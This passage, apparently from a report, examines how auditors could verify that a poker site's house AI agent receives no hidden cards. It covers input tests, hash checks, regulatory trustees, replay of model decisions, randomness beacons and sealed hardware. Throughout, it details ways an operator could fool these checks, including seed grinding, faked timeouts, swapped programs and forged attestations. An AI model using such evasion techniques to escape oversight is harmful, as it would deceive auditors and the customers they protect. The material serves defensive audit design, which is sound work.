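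The auditor then reads the code that prepares the house agent's inputs. The rigged odds calculator is easy to spot in its code, though hard to detect from its answers. Reading the language model's weights does not help, so the auditor has to concentrate on what reaches the model.

On a test copy of the site, the auditor can run the noninterference test on the agent's inputs instead of its actions. The auditor deals the same hand twice, changing only the opponent's cards from two kings to a seven and a two, and keeps details such as the time and the hand number the same. The auditor then compares everything that reached the agent, character by character. If anything differs, the agent's inputs depend on the hidden cards.

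An auditor's test needs far less data than a customer's, since the auditor does not have to wait for the leak to change a bet. Once all the shared cards are out, a script can try all 990 hands that a single opponent might hold. But an operator could write a leak that works only against certain customers, or only when the pot exceeds $10,000, which a test with a $100 pot would miss. The auditor needs to read the code to know which conditions to try.

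The auditor next tests the network by trying to connect from the house agent's machine to the card database, the fraud team's copy and the machines that host customers' agents. Each attempt should fail. The auditor also has to check the permitted connections, because a message service that both the card server and the agent can use may carry cards between them. An administrator can usually reopen a blocked connection in a few minutes, so the results apply only to the network as it was that day.

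Interviews can uncover ways for hidden information to reach an agent that do not appear in the code. An auditor might ask the engineer on night duty what happens when the house agent freezes mid-hand. If the engineer opens the full table record and types an instruction to the agent, a person who can see every card is influencing its play. Support staff are worth interviewing too, since the call from Pipeline's help desk to its affiliate would not have appeared in any query log.

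### Does the running program match the reviewed one?

An operator could show the auditor code that keeps participants' information hidden, then run different code. Gambling regulators have dealt with this problem for years, because a casino could do the same with a slot machine. The 2026 draft of GLI-19, from Gaming Laboratories International, has one of the more detailed procedures for addressing it.

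The testing laboratory normally receives the source code and the means to compile it. The program the laboratory compiles must be identical to the one the company submitted, which rules out a submission built from different code. The hash of the approved program can then serve as a reference.

The live system must hash its critical components at least once every 24 hours, and whenever the regulator asks, and signal a failure if any of them is not an authentic copy of the approved version. It must record each check, including the expected hash, the computed hash and the time. A dishonest operator could rig the checking program to print the expected hash every time, so the draft also requires a third-party method of checking that works independently of any software in the system. The laboratory must evaluate that method before certification.

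If the operator knows that a daily check runs at 3 a.m., it can install a leaking program at 4 a.m. and restore the approved one an hour later. Surprise checks make this riskier. If the leaking program runs for one hour every day and the regulator checks once a day at a random time, each check has a 1 in 24 chance of catching it. The chance of catching it within 30 days is then 1 − (23/24)³⁰, or about 72%. Surprise checks work only if the operator cannot swap the programs back between the request and the check.

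The draft accepts hashes as short as 128 bits, which is a weakness when the operator writes the software. Finding a second program that matches the hash of an existing one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. But if the operator can adjust both programs before submitting either, it needs only about 2⁶⁴ attempts to produce a leaking version and a non-leaking version with the same hash. That would be expensive but possible for a rich company. A 256-bit hash such as SHA-256 removes the problem.

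The draft's list of critical components includes programs, libraries, configurations and some database elements, but does not mention language models. Hash checks suit some parts of a house agent much better than others.

| Part of the house agent | Can the auditor compare it with an approved hash? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the operator runs the model itself |
| Standing instructions | Yes, until the operator edits them |
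| Code of the tools | Yes, but not the answers the tools return |
| Current state of the game | No, because it changes with every bet |
| Memory | No, because the agent rewrites it |
| Sampling seed | No, because each decision may need a new one |

For the last three, the auditor can check only the program that produces them. If an outside provider runs the model, the operator cannot hash the weights because it does not hold them.

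Updates also complicate testing. Under the draft, a regulator's change management programme decides which changes need new tests. An operator may edit its agent's instructions every week, and a laboratory test for each edit would be slow and costly. But one added sentence, such as an instruction to obey notes from a particular file, could open a privileged channel. A cheaper rule might exempt wording edits that the operator logs, and require a new test for any change in where the inputs come from.

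### Comparing the agent's play with everyone's cards

An inside auditor can also repeat the customers' statistical tests with much better data. A customer knows only their own cards and perhaps those shown at the end of a hand, while the auditor can see all the cards at every table, including those in hands that ended early.

Suppose the house agent plays a million hands at six-player tables and decides first in about one hand in six, before it can learn anything from its opponents' behaviour. The auditor compares these 167,000 decisions among hands in which the agent held the same cards, because those cards affect which ones its opponents can hold. If the agent raises about 20% of the time, the auditor could detect a difference of roughly half a percentage point in how often it raises against strong and weak opposing cards. A customer who played 746 hands in a year, the average in the database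 that Potter van Loon and colleagues used, would see about 124 such decisions and could detect only a difference of around 20 percentage points.

For later decisions, the extra data makes rare leaks easier to find, but the auditor has as much trouble as customers do telling a leak from a good inference.

### The trustee at Google

Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser led to one of the better-documented attempts to monitor a barrier inside a company. These cookies are small pieces of data that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, and Google intended to replace them with its own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. Google also sells advertising in competition with other firms, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was concerned that rivals would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it.

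In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google. Once Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies, Google's advertising systems would not use people's Chrome browsing history to track them for advertising, and similar limits would apply to other data. According to the CMA's *Comparison of final commitments* (2022), Google would appoint and pay a monitoring trustee, but the CMA had to approve the choice and could withdraw its approval.

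Every quarter the trustee had to describe the technical barriers between the data and the advertising systems, and summarise its review of the access logs, listing every access by those systems or related staff with its justification. A house agent's auditor could produce the same kind of report for hole cards. The trustee also reviewed Google's rules on contacts between the Chrome and advertising teams, and its internal process for staff to report breaches.

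The CMA approved ING Bank as trustee on 23 March 2022. According to the CMA (2022), ING's mandate included proposing corrective measures to Google and promptly reporting any suspected breach, even an inadvertent one. Analysing data flows inside Google takes specialised skills, but the CMA did not approve a technical expert, the consultancy S-RM, until six months later. ING drew up the shortlist and interviewed candidates with the CMA, which required checks for conflicts of interest at the start and afterwards.

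Much of the early work concerned people and procedures. The CMA (2022) reported that ING had tested how the internal groups designing the Privacy Sandbox worked together, and that more than 90% of those groups' staff had completed training. Google also had to record its design decisions in more detail so that the trustee could challenge them.

Tracing the data took longer. In April 2023 the trustee was still developing plans to investigate data flows within Google, including the risk that data might be used from secondary storage (CMA, 2023). A year later, the CMA (2024) reported that the trustee was still building a deeper understanding of Google's internal controls. The work was less urgent than it might have been, because the limits on data would apply only after the cookies had gone. But an operator that promises customers an audit of its house agent should probably expect mapping the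 data to be slow, even though a poker site is far simpler than Google.

Other companies asked whether Google's limits on using browsing history for advertising also covered information derived from that history. If Google drew inferences from people's browsing for another purpose and fed them into its advertising models, the promise would lose some of its value. Google replied that its controls would prevent both direct and indirect use. An auditor could not confirm this from a log of who opened the browsing history, because the inferences might be stored in a different dataset with a harmless name. The auditor would have to trace every program that reads the history and check what it writes. The same problem arises if a poker site computes a "player aggression score" from unrevealed cards and gives it to its house agent.

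ING reported no concerns in its first report, in May 2022, and the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* records that ING still reported no breach in its assessment for the last quarter of 2024. This is only weak evidence that the data barrier worked, because the main limits on data never took effect. Google announced in July 2024 that it would not remove third-party cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped a planned prompt that would have let users choose whether to allow them.

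The CMA (2025) released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, at Google's request, after about three years and eight months of a planned six years. All fifteen respondents to the consultation opposed the release, and some feared that Google could change its mind again. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies and that it had no evidence that Google was planning anything similar.

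### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's promise to the European Commission not to use independent sellers' data in its own retail business is closer to the case of a house agent, because Amazon was competing with those sellers when the promise took effect. A trustee monitors this promise too. SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* notes that the final version gave the trustee more power through extra notification duties and created a central complaint system for sellers and delivery firms that suspect a breach.

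A complaint system can bring the auditor information that is not in any log. A seller may notice that Amazon matches its prices within minutes of an unpublished change, and the trustee can then examine the records for that product and that day. The poker players who exposed Absolute Poker might have got an answer sooner if they could have taken their hand records to somebody with access to the servers. But a complaint system depends on someone becoming suspicious, so it would do little against an operator that leaks rarely.

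The separation has to work within one store. Amazon's *2026 compliance report annex 1* (2026), submitted under the Digital Markets Act, describes a single service that shows customers Amazon's own offers alongside those of other sellers. When Amazon made the promise, it said it would still be able to run the store efficiently. Some of its systems therefore have a legitimate reason to process sellers' data, and a monitor has to check what those systems pass on. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* that consumers would benefit only if the Commission made sure Amazon applied its commitments in practice.

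An older American monitor, the Technical Committee that supervised Microsoft's compliance with an antitrust decree, had more direct access. It had staff at Microsoft's offices and could interview employees, read source code and test products. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) attributes the committee's success largely to this access. The committee also turned broad wording in the decree into measurable benchmarks. An auditor of a house agent would need to do the same with a phrase like "no privileged access", for example by allowing no unexplained reads of live hands.

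### Logs, scope and timing

A log shows only the access it records, so a database log may miss someone who copies a backup disk, a support worker who reads the cards on a screen, or a program that takes them from the game server's memory before they reach the database. An administrator may also be able to turn off the log or delete entries. Absolute Poker, for example, deleted its logs. The GLI-19 draft makes this harder to hide by requiring a record of changes to audit settings, but that record is also on the operator's system.

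The operator could publish a hash of the day's log every evening. This would expose any later deletion, but not an entry the operator had left out before publishing.

The operator also helps decide what the auditor may examine. ING's mandate covered specific paragraphs of Google's commitments, which did not extend to the separate Privacy Sandbox for Android phones. The limits on data allowed Google to use it to fight spam and fraud, so ING had to check that this access was not used for other purposes. A poker site would have a similar reason to let its fraud team see live hands, because players who share their cards are easiest to stop during a game. If the auditor's contract excludes the fraud team's systems, an accurate report may still miss the easiest way for hidden cards to reach the house agent.

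An audit covers a limited period, and the operator can change the system the next day. The CMA described each of ING's quarterly reports as "a snapshot in time", although the monitoring was continuous. GLI-19's operational audits are annual unless the regulator sets another interval. Suppose an auditor inspects a poker site every January and an engineer connects the house agent to the card database in February. If the engineer removes the connection before the next audit, the auditor can find it only in the past year's logs and configuration records, so the contract should require the operator to keep them for at least a year.

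## Can the agent's decisions be replayed from its declared inputs?

Replay tests individual decisions by the house agent. The operator records everything the agent received before it acted, and an auditor later runs the same model on that record to see whether it takes the same action. If the agent folded because it had also seen an opponent's two kings, the model may well call when rerun on a record that omits them. Reading the operator's code shows the auditor what the agent should receive, but not what it did receive in a particular hand.

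### Recording before acting

The operator first commits to the model's weights by publishing their hash. Then, for each decision, it assembles the complete input: the standing instructions, the agent's own cards, the bets so far, tool results, memory and the sampling seed. It publishes a commitment to this input, using a new random string each time, before the agent's action appears at the table. If an auditor later selects that decision, the operator reveals the input and the string so that the auditor can check them against the commitment, rerun the model and compare the resulting action with the original.

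Publishing the hash before the agent acts leaves the operator only a few seconds to search for inputs that would reproduce a decision made with hidden information. An operator that wrote up its records at the end of the day could run the agent with the kings in view and keep the fold. It would then have hours to find an innocent note, such as "this customer rarely bluffs", that makes the model fold without seeing the kings.

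*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows what part of such a log might look like. It simulates a second-hand market in which AI agents list goods, haggle and rate one another. The event log records the time, inputs and result of every request an agent makes to the platform, including blocked requests. Replay also needs the exact text the model read before each request, because an operator could slip a secret into that text without changing the platform's log.

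The log must also be complete. Customers can help check this, because their own hand records list every action the house agent took against them. Any action without a matching log entry should count as a failed check.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

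A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, or word fragment, it writes. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although it always chose its most likely token.

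Rounding errors usually have no visible effect. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can turn a call into a fold, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. An auditor who demanded identical text would therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting any plausible text would let cheats through.

### Checking despite the noise

Karvonen and colleagues use the seed to narrow the range of acceptable answers. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so rounding is the only legitimate reason for the rerun to choose a different token. If the rerun's totals are 7.31 for "call" and 7.30 for the recorded "fold", rounding could reasonably explain the difference. If they are 9.0 and 7.3, something else probably influenced the agent.

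In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost perfectly identified a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each from 300 tokens of output, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Large errors such as a wrong seed generally took 100 to 500 tokens to detect, and subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 or more.

These results combine evidence from many tokens, whereas a house agent's dishonest decision might be the single word "fold". Requiring the agent to write out its reasoning before it acts would help, because a leaked card could then affect dozens of tokens. The experiments did not test whether the method would detect an extra card in the prompt.

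*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It records a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs, compressing the 128 largest values from the last layer into 258 bytes after every 32 tokens. The researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, including a very short one to praise tacos, then checked the output against the original prompt. In every case, at least 67 of the 128 values failed to match, compared with a permitted maximum of 38. Untampered runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatches.

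The test had no false alarms and caught every altered prompt, but Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. Checking is fast because the model can process a finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a project that used the method to check work done on strangers' computers, reports that checks ran up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

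A valid fingerprint is weak evidence that an operator did not cheat deliberately. The operator could choose "fold" with the opponent's cards in view, then run the model on the declared prompt with "fold" already filled in and record a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such methods show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. The extra run cancels the savings for a company that uses a cheaper model to cut computing costs. But the expense is small for a poker operator with $500 at stake, so its auditor also needs to check the choice of token against the seed.

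More recent work tries to remove the noise altogether. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that unmodified software gives results identical to the last bit if the auditor reproduces five conditions: the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the way the operator divides the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so the auditor would not need to see them.

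A few compressed models were an exception, because their software adds numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so an auditor doesn't need the same hardware. The program exactly matched the results for a small model, but it does not yet cover the "mixture-of-experts" design of most leading models, in which each token uses only part of the network.

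The operator can also make its own system repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip gave identical results, although a different type of chip gave slightly different scores. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that gave the same tokens whether a request ran alone or with 31 others, for all 32 prompts on each of three models. An operator that wants auditors to replay its agent has good reason to choose such a system, because rounding errors then can't explain a suspicious fold.

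### How many decisions to replay

Suppose the house agent used undeclared inputs in a fraction p of its decisions, and that each of these fails replay. The chance that k random replays catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of decisions would fail replay, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. That chance is about the same for a site with ten million decisions as for one with 100,000.

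Some dishonest decisions will pass, because the agent would have taken the same action without the secret. These decisions don't harm customers in the hands where they occur, but they make the leak harder to find. The table shows about how many replays are needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Share of decisions with undeclared inputs | If all of them fail replay | If half of them fail |
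|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The computing cost is small. Cankaya uses an average of 6,000 tokens for a request and its answer, so 300 replays would process 1.8 million tokens and should cost only a few dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues give. Even 30,000 replays might cost only several hundred dollars, so auditors can afford to sample large pots more heavily.

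False alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost. If an honest decision had a 1% chance of failing replay, 300 replays would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, the same result expected from the cheat. The auditor would then have to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, which takes roughly 1,000 replays. If replay reproduces honest decisions exactly, one unexplained mismatch is enough to justify an investigation.

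### Who picks the sample

An operator that knew which decisions the auditor would check could cheat in all the others. It must therefore finalize its log before anyone knows the sample, and someone else must choose the sample.

If the sample were derived from the published hashes alone, the operator could change one random string, see which decisions the new hashes selected, and repeat until the sample contained no dishonest ones. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for a similar search with a small model. In the example with 300 replays, one sample in 20 contains no dishonest decisions, so at that speed the search would take about a quarter of a second.

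*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a randomness beacon to choose the sample. The beacon is a network of computers that publishes a new random value every three seconds and that no single member controls. The data's owner registers hashes of the data with several independent servers, and the beacon value from two rounds later selects the sample. Anyone can check the selection afterwards.

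An operator could still register several versions of the same log, wait for each version's sample, and show the auditor only the cleanest. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor samples 10%, one attempt escapes detection with probability 0.35, and five hidden attempts raise this to 0.88.

Their remedy is to agree on a name for each log in advance, such as "house agent, 7 October", and have each server accept only one log under that name. If the auditor requires a receipt from every server, a single honest server prevents a second draw. The auditor also asks the servers directly which log they hold, since an operator that dislikes its sample might claim that the registration failed.

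### Trying seeds until the answer fits

Even with a complete log and a fair sample, an operator that knows the opponent's cards can still try several seeds before recording one. If the model would fold with probability one half, at least one of five seeds will produce a fold with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The operator then logs only that seed, and the replay gives the same fold.

Less likely actions take more tries. An action with probability 20% needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of success, and one with probability 5% needs 59. If the action is a single token, the operator needs to run the model only once, because the seed affects only the noise added to the scores. The operator can then test thousands of seeds with little extra compute.

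In the earlier toy game, the honest agent called 60% of the time and broke even. An operator that could try five seeds per decision would call about 99% of the time against a Low card and 8% against a High one. It would gain an average of $4.56 a hand, out of the $5 available to a player who sees the card, and every decision would pass replay.

Recording the seed does not prevent this. *EigenAI* lets users vary the seed and verify that the output matches the receipt. That protects a customer who chooses the seed, but a house agent's operator would choose its own seed.

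One fix is to remove chance by making the agent always take its most likely token, so there is no seed. This may suit a shopping agent, but a poker agent that never varied its play would be easy to exploit because opponents would learn which hands it bluffs with.

A better fix for poker is to let a public random source determine the seed. The operator commits to a secret key k before play starts. For each decision it publishes the hash of the input, without the seed, and waits for the next suitable beacon value R. The seed is then

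seed = H(k, R, hand number, decision number).

The operator cannot choose R, and it cannot change k or the input after R appears. Each decision therefore has exactly one valid seed, which the auditor can recompute. Customers who knew the model could use the seed to help predict the agent's play, but they cannot work it out without the key.

The input has to come before R for the same reason the operator can't freely choose the seed. If the operator knew the seed first, it could reword the prompt or reorder the notes in the agent's memory until the model folded. As before, the operator must not control the shuffle.

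If the beacon follows the timing Karamuk and colleagues use, each decision takes an extra three to six seconds. That delay might be acceptable in poker, but it is too long for a trading agent. A faster market could use one beacon value for a whole session if the operator commits in advance to a fixed prompt template and the auditor checks that every input follows it.

The operator can also misuse failures. Once R appears, the operator can compute that the agent will call, see that the opponent holds kings, and let the agent time out so that the server folds the agent's hand. Lim and Yong note that a party under audit can refuse to answer after seeing an unfavourable random value, and that retries must not give it a new one. A crashed decision should therefore restart with the same input and seed. If the agent still times out, the auditor should replay the decision and count it as a failure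 if the replay gives anything but a fold.

### Who may read the logs

The logs contain the house agent's folded hands, its instructions and its notes on individual customers. In a marketplace, they may also contain customers' messages, addresses and budgets. Publishing them would expose customers' private information and show opponents how the agent plays.

Most of this can stay private because each entry has its own random string, so opening 300 entries reveals nothing about the contents of the rest. Karamuk and colleagues note that the opened entries may still be sensitive, so the auditor needs rules about who may read them and when to delete them. The operator should hand over the opened entries only after the hand or auction has ended, since an auditor who received live cards could leak them.

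Replaying a decision also requires the model's weights. If the house agent uses a model that anyone can download, customers could replay its decisions in hands they played, but this would reveal the agent's folded cards to them. If the weights are secret, only an auditor with access to them can replay the decisions, and customers have to trust the auditor's report. An operator that rents its model from an outside provider may be unable to offer replay unless the provider agrees to keep the version fixed, accept the seed and let the auditor rerun the requests.

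### Secrets that replay cannot find

A successful replay shows that the declared inputs lead to the recorded action, but not where those inputs came from. For example, if a rigged odds calculator gave the agent false odds that made it fold, the log would contain those odds and the replay would also fold.

An auditor can catch that trick by rerunning the calculator too, if the log includes the agent's request to it. Other inputs, such as notes in the agent's memory, are harder to check. A note that reads "play cautiously this evening" may be a summary of earlier hands or a message from someone who can see the cards. The auditor can recompute the note only by replaying every step that led to it, which is impossible if an employee typed it.

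The weights raise the same difficulty. If the operator trained the model on customers' unrevealed cards, the rerun reproduces any advantage that training gave the agent, because it uses the same weights.

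## Can sealed hardware prove what the agent received?

Replay relies on a log that the operator wrote on a machine it controls. Some processors can limit that control by running a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts. A TEE is designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or tampering with that memory. An operator could run its house agent or the program that deals the cards in a TEE, and let customers check which program is running there.

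Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that sealed hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the people whose data it processes. On a poker site, the operator would run the chip, a manufacturer such as AMD or Intel would secure it, and the hole cards would belong to the players. Players would then have to trust the manufacturer, which is an improvement as long as the manufacturer isn't playing in the game.

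### From the chip maker's key to the player

Players cannot look inside the machine, so they rely on attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the program it is running. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) traces the attestation steps in a WhatsApp service that summarises messages on AMD chips. A poker server could use the same steps.

A private key is used to make a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. AMD holds a root private key, and the player's poker software contains the matching public key. AMD uses the root key to sign an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for each chip's own key. The chip keeps its private key in a separate security processor.

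When the operator starts the sealed program, the chip computes a hash of the software, called the measurement. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the sealed memory. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement and the program's public key.

The player's software checks the chip's signature on the report and follows AMD's signatures back to the root key it already has. It compares the measurement with a published list of approved programs. If everything matches, it opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the program's private key can complete.

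Including the program's public key in the report stops the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine while connecting the player to another. The report should also contain a random value that the player's software has just chosen, or the operator could reuse an old report.

The list of approved programs also needs protection, because an operator could otherwise add a version that leaks hidden information and direct a few players to it. In the WhatsApp service, an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps a public log of the approved software and of hashes of the language model's prompts. A house agent would need the same public record of its software and its prompt hashes.

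### What should the operator seal?

The narrowest design seals only the house agent. The sealed area holds the agent's weights, instructions, tools and memory, along with a program that accepts only the public table feed and the agent's own cards. The agent signs each action with a key created inside the sealed area, so customers know that no other program made the decision. It can also draw its own random numbers, which stops the operator from picking a convenient sampling seed. Meta already runs language models on sealed Nvidia processors, so this is technically possible.

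The card server stays outside the sealed hardware, so the operator still holds every card and writes the agent's feed. It could hide a secret in a permitted message, for example by relaying bets slightly late when an opponent is strong, if it has trained the agent to respond to the delay. It could also fake a crash after an unwelcome call, to give the agent a new random draw. A second house agent, playing under a customer's name, could read the card server directly.

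A sealed dealer avoids most of this. The dealer shuffles inside the sealed area and encrypts each player's hole cards with that player's key. The operator relays messages it cannot read, so the house agent, the support staff and any undeclared house account have no database of cards to consult. The operator can still give its agent any model, prompt or seed. Players can check the dealer because their own software connects to it.

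A sealed dealer could have stopped the cheating at UltimateBet, because the hidden software on the server would have changed the measurement. It would not stop an operator from running three of the six players at a table and pooling their cards, since each account would receive only the cards the rules allow it to see. The operator's fraud team would also lose its live view of hands, although the dealer could release the hands after play.

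Bidders encrypt their bids to a sealed auctioneer, which announces the winner at the deadline. The auctioneer may save its progress on the operator's disk so that it can recover from a crash. The operator could then let the auction finish, learn that the winning bid was $740, restore a copy from one minute before the deadline and enter a house bid of $741. To prevent this, an outside server could record each stage of the auction and refuse to let any stage happen twice. The auctioneer also needs a trustworthy clock, or the operator could set it ahead and see the bids early.

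Sealing the dealer does not protect cards once they reach a customer's agent that runs in ordinary memory on the operator's machines. An operator that hosts third-party agents would therefore have to seal each agent too, and let customers check the hosting software before they upload any instructions. This may be the most useful design for a marketplace, because it can keep a shopper's budget almost as private as running the agent on the shopper's own computer would. If the agent sends its prompts to an outside model provider, that provider needs sealed machines as well.

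Sealing the dealer and the hosted agents does more than sealing the house agent because the secrets never reach the operator. The operator then has to show that one fairly short program does not leak the cards. If it seals the house agent instead, the cards stay in a database it can read, and it has to show that none of them reach the agent by any route or in any form.

### Attesting to a program that leaks

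Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is free of leaks. If the approved dealer program contained a line that copied every hand to a file, it would still match the approved measurement and pass the check. Someone therefore has to read the program's code for leaks, and the measurement has to cover everything that can change the program's behaviour.

WhatsApp's summaries run on Meta's Private Processing system. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) set the requirement that no other system, including Meta's own, could access a user's data during processing. It also required that any attempt to weaken this protection either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable.

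Two security firms reviewed WhatsApp's Private Inference before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded a configuration file after the chip had taken the measurement used for attestation. A malicious insider could have used that file to run extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid.

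In another case, the measurement did not cover the tables that tell a sealed machine what hardware it has, so whoever controlled the host could have added a fake device with access to protected memory. The reports also lacked a fresh random value, so an attacker who broke into the system once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at the British security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the same system and reported 21 findings. One was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known flaws, because nothing checked that the approval was recent. Both firms found that the WhatsApp app did not properly check how up to date the chip's security software was.

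Meta fixed the severe problems that Trail of Bits found and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A poker site would have less money than Meta to spend on reviews, but a dealer program is much smaller than a service that runs language models, so reviewers would have less to check.

Even a correct program can reveal secret information through the way it uses memory. A tool called TDXRay lets a computer's owner trace which parts of memory a sealed Intel machine running on it is using, without reading the contents. AMD says in its *TDXRay* advisory that the techniques were already known and that it does not promise its own sealed machines will prevent them. It advises programmers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on the secret.

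A fast program for ranking poker hands may look up each combination of cards in a large table. If the operator can see which part of the table the dealer reads, it may be able to narrow down the cards. The dealer should therefore not rank any hands before the betting ends.

### Who can check, and who owns the keys?

Apple goes furthest in letting outsiders inspect what it runs. Its phones send some AI requests to servers that Apple designed. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phones send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so staff cannot log in to fix a fault and see a user's data while doing so.

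Apple promised to publish every software version it uses within 90 days of logging it. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the source code and test environment Apple gives researchers, including the code that builds and checks attestations. An operator that adopted this scheme for a dealer should publish each version before using it, since a version that leaks hidden information could earn a lot in 90 days.

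Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) welcomed much of the design but warned that it gives users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. That may be acceptable to a phone user, but if Apple also played poker against the user, the attestation signatures would trace back to a key held by the user's opponent.

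Google's Private AI Compute has a stronger form of the same weakness. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on 100 person-days of work by ten NCC Group consultants. The user's phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. A central Google system, rather than the phone, checks a server's attestation before allowing it to use the matching private key.

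Anderson and colleagues concluded that users were well protected from malicious insiders and that Google had limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. They considered this remaining risk unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware can build in a way to extract data. At the time of the review, Google published hashes of its programs but did not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to.

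A user whose emails Google summarises mainly needs protection from a rogue employee, but a customer who plays against a house agent also needs protection from the organisation running it, which would profit from looking at the customer's hidden information.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, states that nobody, including its most senior administrators, can log in to the machines that run customers' programs or read their memory. AWS designed the system behind this claim, called Nitro, and hired NCC Group to review it.

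In the French edition of that review, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims. AWS announced that the review had "affirmed our claims". Redford and Kuan relied on interviews and documents, did no hands-on testing, and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. The review also excluded physical security and the core software that separates customers from one another.

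Redford and Kuan also argue that AWS has no commercial reason to let its staff see customers' data. That is plausible for a company that rents out computers, but not for an operator whose own agent is one of the participants.

### Audits inside the sealed area

Sealed hardware could also help with replay, where customers must otherwise trust an auditor because the operator will not publish its model. The operator and its customers could agree on a short audit program and run it in a sealed machine. The operator would send in the encrypted weights and logs. The program would check them against the published commitments, replay a random sample of 300 decisions, and output only the number of failures. Attestation would show which audit program produced the result, and nobody outside the operator would see the weights or the agent's folded hands.

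The output has to be small, with its format fixed in advance, because free text might reveal the agent's strategy. The audit would also have the same limits as replay, since a sealed machine that receives a false log will run its checks correctly on false data. The audit should not run on the operator's own computer, because the operator has a motive to forge a good result.

### Attacks by the owner of the machine

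In 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access to a server fits a small device between the processor and its memory. Two more attacks in 2026 targeted AMD chips and required no such device.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | physical access and about $1,000 of equipment | attestation keys of Intel chips with an older type of memory |
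| Battering RAM (2025) | physical access and a device costing under $50 | the power to read and change sealed memory on the same generation of Intel chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | physical access and a device costing under $1,000 | sealed data on current Intel and AMD servers, and Intel attestation keys |
| Fabricked (2026) | control of the server as its host | the memory of sealed AMD machines, and the power to forge their reports |
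| Milan seed extraction (2026) | software alone | the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD chips |

The manufacturers said their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *More Information Encrypted Memory Frameworks* acknowledges that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks can expose attestation keys but says both are outside the scope of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on its newer chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations.

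SecurityWeek reported that Intel recommended an extra encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software updates could not fix the flaw. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing it would require changing the processor's built-in memory encryption.

Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one hand of cards, because the thief can sign a report stating that the honest dealer is running in a sealed area while a different program runs in ordinary memory. The player's software would trace the signatures to the manufacturer's root key and find nothing wrong. Publishing the source code would not help, because the forged report would name the published program. TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's processors, according to SecurityWeek, so a sealed house agent would be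 no safer than a sealed dealer.

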